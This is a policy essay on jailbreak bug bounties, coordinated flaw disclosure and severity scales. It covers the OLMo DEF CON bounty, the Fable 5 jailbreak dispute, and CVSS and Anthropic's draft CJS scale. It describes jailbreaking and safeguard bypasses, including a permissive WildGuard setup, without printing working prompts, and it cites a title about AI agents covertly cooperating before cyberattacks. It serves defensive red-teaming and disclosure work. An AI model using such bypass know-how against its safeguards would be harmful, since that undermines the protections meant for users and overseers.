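*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an open bounty held at DEF CON in Las Vegas in 2024. Over two days, 495 participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

The organisers paid participants for showing that OLMo departed from its documentation. They wrote a model card with deliberately unachievable claims, including support for all common uses of a language model, so that participants would have plenty to disprove. A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged each report on three criteria:

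- significance: whether the problem mattered;
- evidence: whether the data supported the claim;
- consistency: whether the behaviour violated the documentation.

The panel checked the easy points first and fully reviewed only the reports that passed. It sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because a participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure rather than evidence that the model failed systematically. In ordinary software, one working attack is usually enough to prove a vulnerability, but the panel wanted to know whether OLMo failed more often or more broadly than documented.

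Many participants found this frustrating, so on the first day the panel added a $50 prize for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic failures. Many participants then mass-produced jailbreaks to collect $50 each, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying the smaller prize for jailbreaks.

One security engineer was annoyed by both the original rule and the change. He kept talking to the panel, learned to demonstrate general failures, and earned $2,350, including two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues think he would not have persisted without the early $50 payments. They recommend that companies reward single examples, within limits.

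While processing reports, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected OLMo's safeguard, a separate model called WildGuard, in an unusually permissive way. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system should have returned a guaranteed refusal. Instead, it prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse. This made jailbreaks easier, and participants didn't know about it. Some reports therefore revealed as much about the event's setup as about the two models. A commercial bounty could have the same problem if the company tested a different configuration from the one its customers use.

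Participants also had no built-in way to label each answer as harmful or harmless, so they had to explain their judgements in free text. The panel had to settle questions well outside computing, such as whether a chemical formula was dangerous or whether an image that is taboo in one culture should count as harmful everywhere.

Recording every prompt and answer worked very well because participants couldn't hide the attempts in which OLMo behaved properly. Spot checks caught several reports whose claims did not match the data. Most companies with hosted models could keep the same records by giving bounty participants dedicated accounts.

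The exercise also shows a weakness of judging flaws against a model's documentation. A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel accepted the report and changed the model card to rule out legal advice. The change warned users who read it, but the model kept answering legal questions as before. A database could list such a flaw as fixed, so it would be clearer to record changes to documentation separately from changes to the model or its safeguards.

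### British principles for safeguard programmes

In September 2025 the UK's NCSC and AI Security Institute published advice for companies that want outsiders to report ways around their safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses* adapts the NCSC's existing guidance on software. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, it also draws on the institute's experience of judging a public contest, run by the company Gray Swan, to break AI agents.

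The two agencies want a developer to have mature security management before it invites reports, because its staff may otherwise mishandle them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists three further principles. The developer should define the scope clearly enough for participants to know what counts as success. It should review its safeguards internally and deal with the weaknesses it finds before launch. It should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing conversations.

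The OLMo organisers would have benefited from all three. An internal review might have caught the permissive WildGuard setting, and a clearer definition of success could have prevented many of the rejected reports. Preparation can also save money, since a developer that launches a bounty too early pays outsiders to find problems its own staff could have found.

The agencies warn that handling reports can take a lot of work and that a programme does not in itself make a model safer. They leave hard questions open, including what to offer participants, how public a programme should be and how developers should cooperate on attacks that work across models. Anthropic, OpenAI and their critics disagree on these points, so the agencies' principles are more useful for running a programme than for deciding its terms.

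### What bounty results can measure

A confirmed report proves that a flaw existed in the version the finder tested. The number of confirmed reports is therefore a minimum for the number of flaws, provided the company counts distinct flaws consistently. Inferring anything from an absence of reports is much harder.

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran an external bounty in which testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Insurance Journal (2026). If such testers find universal jailbreaks at random but at a steady average rate, finding none in 1,000 hours is still compatible with a true rate as high as about one every 330 hours, the upper end of a 95% confidence range. The rate can also be completely different for other testers. The UK AI Security Institute, using a stronger method, got past Fable 5's safeguards within hours. The bounty result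 was useful evidence that the safeguards resisted those participants, but a poor guide to what a better-equipped team could do.

A bug bounty's results also depend on how it defines success. In an early test of its classifiers, Anthropic gave 183 participants ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. A jailbreak that got nine detailed answers would not have counted, although those nine could be very dangerous.

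A later challenge had 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams shared $55,000. One passed every level with a universal jailbreak, one used a "borderline-universal" jailbreak, and two used several separate ones. The number of successes was one, two or four, depending on how success is defined. Dividing it by the number of interactions would give a small but largely meaningless failure rate, because most interactions were probably steps in a search rather than independent attacks.

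Rewards also affect the results. OpenAI's main GPT-5 prize went only to the first universal jailbreak, so participants had less reason to look for another after someone had won. At DEF CON, the number of single-prompt jailbreaks rose when the panel started paying $50 for them and presumably fell when it stopped, even though OLMo hadn't changed. A company that excludes hallucinations from its bounty will have few of them in its bounty records, however often its model produces them.

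The bounty a company has to offer for a flaw could be a rough measure of how hard the flaw is to find. If the company has to keep raising its bounty before anyone succeeds, its safeguards have probably improved. But Anthropic's increase from $15,000 to $25,000 doesn't show this by itself, because the company may have wanted to attract more people or valued the result more.

Bounties are better suited to comparing two versions of a safeguard. A developer could randomly assign similarly skilled participants to the old and new versions, with the same questions, time limit and rewards, and compare how long each group took to succeed. To interpret the results of an ordinary bounty, outsiders would need at least the hours spent, the number of active participants, the definition of success, the rewards, and the numbers of submissions accepted and rejected. Developers could publish this information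 without revealing any prompts.

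## Independent reporting and a shared coordination centre

A developer that runs its own reporting channel decides which flaws the channel covers, how serious each one is and when to fix it. It often also decides whether the finder may tell anyone else. A researcher who can't get a software vendor to act on a report can turn to CERT/CC, which contacts the vendor and can publish an advisory. CERT/CC has also published notes on a few jailbreaks, but nobody yet does this routinely for flaws in trained models.

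### Gaps in developers' own channels

Finders take a legal risk before they report anything. Asking a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, and a company's promise not to sue security researchers may not cover jailbreaks if its security programme excludes them. Terms of service may also prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", according to Longpre and Appel in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. A strict reading of these terms could forbid a script that sends the same request hundreds of times, which researchers may need to show how often a model fails.

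New laws have done little to help. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, Disclose.io (2026) examined ten bills on advanced AI from seven US states. Four of the bills have become law. None of the ten imposes any liability on researchers, but none contains a safe harbor for authorised security research that uses a leading model. Disclose.io is mainly concerned with people who use a model to test other systems. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse requests that look like hacking, even if the system's owner has authorised the test. People who test the model's own safeguards send similar requests, so they probably face the same problem.

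Connecticut's law is the most careful of the ten. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what the owner authorised, so developers don't have to include authorised tests among the dangers they plan for. But it doesn't stop them from treating such tests as misuse.

Developers also don't guarantee that they will act on a report. Even FAR.AI, which has many personal contacts among developers, has had uneven experiences. Companies listen, but dispute the severity of flaws and set their own timetables for fixing them. Researchers without such contacts can struggle to reach the right team. Software vendors can be unresponsive too, but governments have begun to require more of them. Cattell and colleagues cite the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires software manufacturers to have a process for coordinated disclosure.

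Longpre and Appel write that many researchers who find a flaw either don't report it or tell only one developer, even when other companies' models have the same flaw. A developer's reporting channel has no built-in way to pass the report on to those companies.

### The origin of coordinated flaw disclosure

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, an adaptation of coordinated vulnerability disclosure to machine learning. They worried about unfair reports as well as unresponsive companies. A report can look damning without showing that the system is faulty, and a company can reject a valid report by claiming that its system is within its normal error rate, which outsiders usually can't check.

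They proposed an independent panel to settle disputes and difficult cases, much as a Root does in the CVE Program. An automated process would help people submit and reproduce flaws, so the panel could focus on cases that need judgement. The panel would judge those cases against an extended model card that described the model's intended purpose and scope in detail.

Cattell and colleagues wanted a model's scope to expand when many people used it in a way its developer hadn't foreseen, so that developers couldn't benefit from claiming very little in the model card. The panel at the DEF CON bounty for OLMo did nearly the opposite when it changed the card to rule out legal advice. Under the expansion rule, bad legal advice would presumably have remained a flaw if enough people were asking OLMo legal questions.

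One of their examples also shows why a report may need several recipients. An independent auditor certifies a model as unbiased, and someone later finds that it is biased against a group the auditor never examined. The developer needs to correct the model, users need to change how they rely on it, and the auditor needs to test future models more widely.

### Reports, legal protection and a coordination centre

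*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) developed these ideas into a broader plan. Its 34 authors have backgrounds in machine learning, law, security, social science and policy. Some had ties to Google, Microsoft, HackerOne or the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC. Their involvement doesn't commit their employers to the plan, and Google still excludes jailbreaks from its bounties.

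The plan starts with a standard flaw report. The finder identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw, states which policy the behaviour violates, and adds tags to help the recipient set priorities. If the flaw concerns a model's outputs, the finder should also state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. FLARE-AI implements much of this.

Developers would also adopt a safe harbor, in which they publish rules of engagement for testers and commit to taking no legal action without evidence that a researcher had broken the rules. This is better than a general statement of goodwill because researchers can check the rules before starting. But each promise binds only the company that makes it, so a researcher who tests models from four developers needs a promise from each. If the promise covered only legal action, a developer could still close the researcher's account,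 which could also end the research.

Longpre and colleagues want bounties and other disclosure programmes to cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Finders could report a flaw anonymously and stay in touch with the developer while it reproduced and mitigated the flaw, which is hard to do by ordinary email.

Finally, a Disclosure Coordination Center would receive reports and send them to everyone who might need to act. That could include training data suppliers, model developers, sites that host copies of the model, makers of apps built on it, and government agencies. The public would hear later. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the delay and handle requests to extend it.

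### One jailbreak under both arrangements

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets detailed help with biological weapons from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It also works in a small company's app that runs on OpenAI's model.

Today, she could apply to Anthropic's private bounty. If Anthropic accepted her, she would sign an agreement that doesn't clearly let her tell OpenAI about the flaw. OpenAI's biology campaign would require a separate application and another NDA, and it might not be open. If neither company accepted her, she could write to their general addresses for model problems without knowing whether anyone would reply. She would have to do the same with xAI. The app's maker would learn of the flaw only if OpenAI passed on the news.

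Anthropic might block the jailbreak within a week, making its own users safer. But the other models could remain vulnerable for months, and the researcher might not be free to warn anyone about them.

Under the 2025 plan, she would send one report to the Disclosure Coordination Center, perhaps stating that the jailbreak worked in 40 of 50 tries on each model. The center would send it to the three developers, the app's maker and the relevant government agencies. Each developer would prepare its own fix, and any developer that needed more time would have to ask the center for it. Once the period ended, the center would tell the public.

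The center still couldn't force xAI to fix anything. CERT/CC can't force software vendors either, but the prospect of publication puts pressure on them. That pressure is weaker with a weapons jailbreak because no responsible center would publish a working prompt. The center could still announce that a serious jailbreak existed and name the developer that hadn't fixed it. That would embarrass the developer and warn its customers, but it might also encourage people to look for the method.

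The plan also leaves some uncertainty about how bounties would be paid. If each developer ran its own bounty, the researcher might collect three rewards for one discovery, or each company might reject the report because a competitor had already received it.

### A clearinghouse or a government process

The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed in August 2026 would pay finders from a bounty funded by the participating developers. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a standard that all the leading developers had helped write, and ask outside specialists to check answers that appeared to meet that standard. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, then allow a limited period for repairs. After that, the finder could publish with credit.

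The clearinghouse would also publish how frequent and severe each model's jailbreaks are and how long they take to fix. Outsiders currently have no comparable figures. But a developer that refused to cooperate might have no repair times to publish, which could make it look better than one that cooperated but was slow to fix jailbreaks. The clearinghouse could prevent this by listing how many reports it had sent to each developer and how many had gone unanswered.

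CNAS would give much of this work to the US government. It proposes a standing process run by the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models. Their staff would take in newly reported jailbreaks, reproduce them along with variants and test them on other developers' models. They would then assess their severity, share the information within government and authorise public disclosure. The two agencies would also meet model providers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders currently had the advantage.

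The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 prompted this proposal. Anthropic described the reported flaw as a potential narrow jailbreak, supported only by verbal evidence. The administration said the report came from a highly credible partner. If a trusted third party had reproduced the jailbreak and tested it on other models, the government would have known more about the danger before it restricted access to Fable 5.

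| | Disclosure Coordination Center | Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse | CNAS's government process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | The center | An independent organisation | CAISI and the NSA |
| Who grades them | The center sorts them by priority; developers assess those they receive | The organisation, with outside specialists | CAISI and the NSA |
| Who pays | Developers fund flaw bounties; Longpre and Appel name no funder for the center | Participating developers fund the bounty | Presumably taxpayers; the proposal includes no bounty |
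| Who can delay publication | The center, including at a developer's request | The organisation, through a limited embargo | The government, which authorises disclosure |

The government process has advantages because its staff could handle classified information about weapons and would not depend on the developers for money. But the NSA also gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign computer systems, so it might want to keep some flaws secret. Researchers and companies outside the United States could be reluctant to send it their findings. Developers might also hesitate to cooperate with a government that had recently forced a model offline in response to a jailbreak report.

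A clearinghouse would be easier for foreign developers to trust, but it would depend on money from the companies it grades. Pooling their contributions would help, because no single company could then threaten most of the clearinghouse's income. It would also need funding for staff and computing, which a bounty fund doesn't cover.

The two nonprofit designs also differ on whether finders can stay anonymous. Longpre and Appel want developers to accept anonymous reports, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to verify each submitter's identity. Identity checks make sense if the clearinghouse sends submitters confidential details or rewards them for weapons jailbreaks, but someone reporting bad medical advice could reasonably stay anonymous.

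### Sharing and publication rights today

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already arranged a formal information-sharing agreement among its members, which include the competitors Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to use it for jailbreaks and to publish how much they use it. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the agreement has led to any repairs. The agreement also gives finders no way to check that a report has reached every affected member.

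Companies have recently given selected outsiders much more access and some freedom to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, would get access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six staff members can publish without an Anthropic veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

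METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much that exception can matter. The evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. They had the right to say so and to list important evidence they couldn't discuss.

A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter to the committee's chair, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers know that METR reached its conclusions with evidence they haven't seen. Disclosing these gaps makes the report more useful than hiding them would, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

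OpenAI's terms are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors and provided for disclosure periods before publication. According to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

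OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, runs for six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the lab is accepting no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve its staff. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It can't publish results about such models, but it will include them in the complete findings it gives to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

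Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. Such a standard could help people compare evaluations. An evaluator who saw training records and one who could use only a public chatbot might both report no problems, but their results deserve very different weight.

Critics say OpenAI has fallen short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In December, EconoTimes'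 *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale researchers had warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

These agreements can't replace a coordination centre, because the developer chooses the evaluators, each agreement covers one company, and other finders get nowhere new to send a report. But a centre could adopt the agreements' better terms. Its staff should be able to publish a finding that embarrasses a developer, say when a developer has withheld evidence, and explain how this affects their conclusions.

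### Risks of a central body

A central store of unfixed flaws would attract thieves, who already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes they accessed no sensitive information in either incident. A store of working jailbreaks for several leading models would be a more tempting target.

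The centre can limit the damage from a leak by storing less data. If ten serious reports arrive each month, it will hold working prompts from about 30 reports at any time if it keeps them for three months, or about ten if it deletes them after one. It could also keep the prompts on machines without an internet connection and send each developer only what it needs. Operating without a centre also carries risks, since developers already store these reports and some frustrated finders post jailbreaks on social media.

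Legal liability is a harder problem, since developers may already be ignoring reports to avoid creating evidence of negligence. A centre would partly remove the benefit of ignoring a report, because it would keep a dated record outside the company. But that record could also make developers unwilling to join. Legislators could stop plaintiffs from using a developer's prompt repair as proof of negligence, while still letting them use evidence that it ignored a report. US courts already apply a similar rule to repairs made after an accident.

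Companies may also refuse to help their competitors. Anthropic justified its redactions to METR's report by saying that the information could speed up other developers. A jailbreak report is less commercially valuable because it describes a weakness rather than a way to build a better model. Companies will probably be less willing to share the data they use to train their defences, which is more valuable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the clearinghouse could host shared datasets securely. Even if no company contributed data, the clearinghouse could still send each developer the reports about its own models.

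The centre could also receive more reports than it can check. The US government is facing this problem with Gold Eagle, a programme for ordinary software bugs that the White House launched on 14 July 2026. It gathers vulnerability findings from government and industry, prioritises them and coordinates repairs. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the programme mainly coordinates and doesn't order companies to fix flaws. At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

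*CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in August the government launched a Gold Eagle tool designed to identify duplicate reports and support validation. Analysts' central question, however, was whether the programme could get flaws fixed, according to *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026). Experts consulted for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown, although they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

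An AI clearinghouse would mostly deal with a few large developers of hosted models instead of many software projects and their users. Repair should therefore be less of a bottleneck, but checking reports would be harder.

Suppose a clearinghouse receives 1,000 jailbreak reports in a month. If specialists spent half a day on each, it would need 500 specialist days, or more than 20 full-time people. Software could first run each reported prompt 100 times on four models, which would take 400,000 requests. If only 5% of the reports passed this check, the specialists' work would fall to 25 days. Developers would have to allow the automated testing, and the software would have to recognise dangerous answers without discarding too many real flaws.

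Reports of bias or bad advice would be harder to filter this way, because people disagree more about what counts as a failure. A new clearinghouse would therefore do better to start with universal jailbreaks that work on models from at least two developers and concern the most dangerous subjects. Once it knew how many reports its staff could handle, it could add the other flaws that Longpre and colleagues want to cover.

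## Scoring how serious a flaw is

People who receive more reports than they can handle have to decide which matter most. In software, they usually start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produced PyTorch's scores of 9.3 and 9.8. Jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent in June 2026, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about whether a particular jailbreak was serious enough to justify restricting a model.

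### How CVSS works

Under version 3.1 of CVSS, an assessor answers eight multiple-choice questions about a vulnerability. Four are about how easy it is to exploit: whether attackers can reach the program over the internet, whether the attack is complicated, whether attackers need an account, and whether a user has to do something, such as open a file. Three are about harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last is whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component.

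Each answer has a fixed value. If the damage can't spread, the score is the sum of two parts:

- exploitability = 8.22 × the values of the four answers about ease, multiplied together;
- impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)), where *C*, *I* and *A* are the values for the three kinds of harm.

If every question gets its worst answer, exploitability is 3.89 and impact is 5.87, for a total of 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. If the attack needs a user to open a file, exploitability falls to 2.84 and the score to 8.8. A slightly different formula applies if the damage can spread. Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the widely used logging library Log4j, got the maximum score of 10 after it became public in December 2021, according to *Unraveling Log4Shell* (2025).

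Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 as low. ProperSky's *What the 10 means on a CVSS score* also lists factors that change over time, including whether working attack code exists and whether a fix is available. These are optional, and most published scores leave them out. Log4Shell therefore still scores 10, although many companies patched it years ago.

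Repair times mean little unless they are reported with the severity of the flaws. Suppose a developer fixes 90 minor flaws in two days each and takes three months to fix each of ten critical ones. Its median repair time is two days, which is accurate but doesn't reflect the ten flaws customers care about most.

### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive security programme.

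Two days later, Amazon called administration officials to report a jailbreak of Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Axios' sources said the jailbreak gave access to parts of Mythos that posed a national security threat. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and the government had not objected. Amazon's role was surprising because it is a major investor in Anthropic. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, also attributed the jailbreak to Amazon's researchers.

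The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A guide for companies from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

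The government said little publicly about the danger beyond vouching for the partner that had reported it. CNAS says another reason for the order was that Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable the model. CNAS also mentions researchers at several companies besides Amazon, whereas Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. In the demonstration it reviewed, Fable 5 had identified a few simple, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, but warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers.

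Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report unpaid at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic that it showed "the model working as intended" for defensive work (quoted in Willison, 2026).

At the end of June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tried the same task on eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report were not especially dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the technique was not, because the technique might have achieved more against harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but doesn't describe any tests on harder targets.

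Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic says that researchers from the government's CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the government's role as approval, writing that officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Miami Herald. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

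The model's return didn't settle how serious the jailbreak had been. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating leading models but chose not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*). Outsiders therefore can't tell how officials would judge the next case.

### Anthropic's severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to get a provisional level.

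| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many attack tasks the technique works for | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
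| Discoverability | How easily attackers can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while getting a model to produce a harmless SQL injection example that is common in tutorials is CJS-0.

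Adding the scores makes sense if each point represents a several-fold increase, because it then resembles multiplying the harm one attacker could do by the number of likely attackers. But very different jailbreaks can get the same total. One might score 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes because it gives expert help with a single vulnerability to someone who spent months developing the technique. Another might score 1 on all four axes because it gives slight help to many more people.

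Assessors can use their judgement to raise the provisional level but not to lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a critical vulnerability in widely used software, if it is more dangerous when combined with other flaws, or if no mitigation is likely soon. This rule stops a developer from arguing down a high total. The developer could still give low scores on the individual axes, most easily on capability gain, because that score depends on which existing tools are chosen for comparison with the model.

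If Anthropic's tests are right, the Fable 5 jailbreak probably provided no capability gain and would be rated CJS-0. An official who disagreed could argue that the eight models were the wrong comparison, or that the technique worked on harder targets. The scale would have made clear what evidence each side needed, though it wouldn't have resolved the dispute.

### When the same behaviour gets a lower score

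Anthropic illustrates capability gain with three versions of a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell. The model does essentially the same thing in each version. Two are set in December 2021, when the jailbreak would have given attackers something very valuable because Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could find the vulnerability. The third uses a present-day model, and because every scanner now detects Log4Shell, the capability gain is zero and the level drops to CJS-0.

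This is reasonable for deciding what to fix today, because a jailbreak that reveals only what a free scanner would is not very urgent to fix. CVSS gives Log4Shell a score of 10 in both years because it rates the vulnerability rather than the advantage an attacker gains from a particular model.

But a moving baseline makes trends hard to interpret. If jailbreaks of a developer's models get lower scores each year, its safeguards may have improved, or attackers may have better tools elsewhere. In the second case, the world has probably become more dangerous despite the lower scores. Developers could also end up excusing one another, because once one company releases a model that helps with a certain kind of attack, jailbreaks that unlock the same help from other companies' models are scored as less severe.

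A related problem arises if the same jailbreak works on four developers' models, because each developer could say that attackers can already get the capability from the other three. Assessors should therefore compare what a jailbroken model does with what other models do without a jailbreak, as Anthropic did when it first responded to the order. The draft doesn't clearly require this comparison.

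Assessors could separate the two causes of a trend by rescoring old cases, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. Suppose a developer's jailbreaks average 2.5 in one year and 1.5 in the next. If assessors rescore the first year's jailbreaks against the second year's tools and get an average of 1.7, the change in outside tools explains 0.8 points of the fall. The remaining 0.2 could reflect better safeguards or a different mix of reports. Rescoring would require developers to keep the date of each assessment, the score on each axis and a list of the tools used for comparison.

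Averages also poorly summarize a scale on which each level is several times worse than the last. One CJS-4 jailbreak and three at CJS-0 have the same average as four at CJS-1. But if each level were five times as serious as the one below, the CJS-4 jailbreak alone would be about 30 times as serious as the four CJS-1 jailbreaks combined. Publishing the number of jailbreaks at each level would be better.

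Scores can also rise without any change to the model. A jailbreak gets 0 for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but the maximum once someone posts it online. A developer that scores reports on arrival will therefore give lower scores than one that waits until after publication.

### Severity and the difficulty of repair

Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise a jailbreak's level if there is no near-term mitigation. This is sensible, since users stay exposed for longer, but it makes severity partly a prediction of repair time. Suppose ten jailbreaks all start at CJS-2. The developer expects to fix eight of them within a week and raises the other two to CJS-3 because it does not know how to block them. An analyst would later find that CJS-3 jailbreaks take longer to fix, but this would largely reflect how the developer assigned the levels.

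Even if critical jailbreaks are harder to block than minor ones, they might get fixed faster because they take priority. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. It is also creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

Analysts could avoid some of this confusion by grouping repair times by the provisional level and listing any increase separately, with the reason for it. CVSS has a milder version of the same problem. In version 3.1, an optional factor reduces the score slightly once an official fix exists, so scores from before and after the fix aren't fully comparable. Version 4.0 dropped that factor.

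### Other scales and criticisms

CNAS proposed four axes on 26 June, shortly before Anthropic outlined its scale. Three are close to Anthropic's, with *universality* corresponding to breadth, *unlocks* to capability gain and *diffusion* to discoverability. The fourth, *depth*, measures whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation or throughout a long task the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth, although it matters for cyberattacks, which often take many steps.

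CNAS's axes apply to jailbreaks in any subject, including weapons, and universality is highest when a technique works across several subjects. But CNAS doesn't give scores or a rule for combining the axes. It wants the government to match its response to the risk. The options range from having the jailbreak patched to restricting the model to verified users or cutting off public access. Officials could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would be useful even against attackers who didn't need the model.

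The bug bounty 0DIN already rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score reflects how many models and vendors a technique affects, how well it works across subjects and how dangerous the results are. The number of vendors is a useful addition to Anthropic's breadth axis, which counts attack tasks and so gives no extra points to a jailbreak that works on every leading model. A clearinghouse would want to know both how many tasks a jailbreak works for and how many vendors it affects.

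The security newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls Anthropic's four criteria a solid start but says they omit how a customer uses the model. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. Anthropic could reply that a developer can't know every customer's setup. CVSS also leaves customers to account for their own setups, and the article expects most of them to skip that step for jailbreaks, as they have with CVSS.

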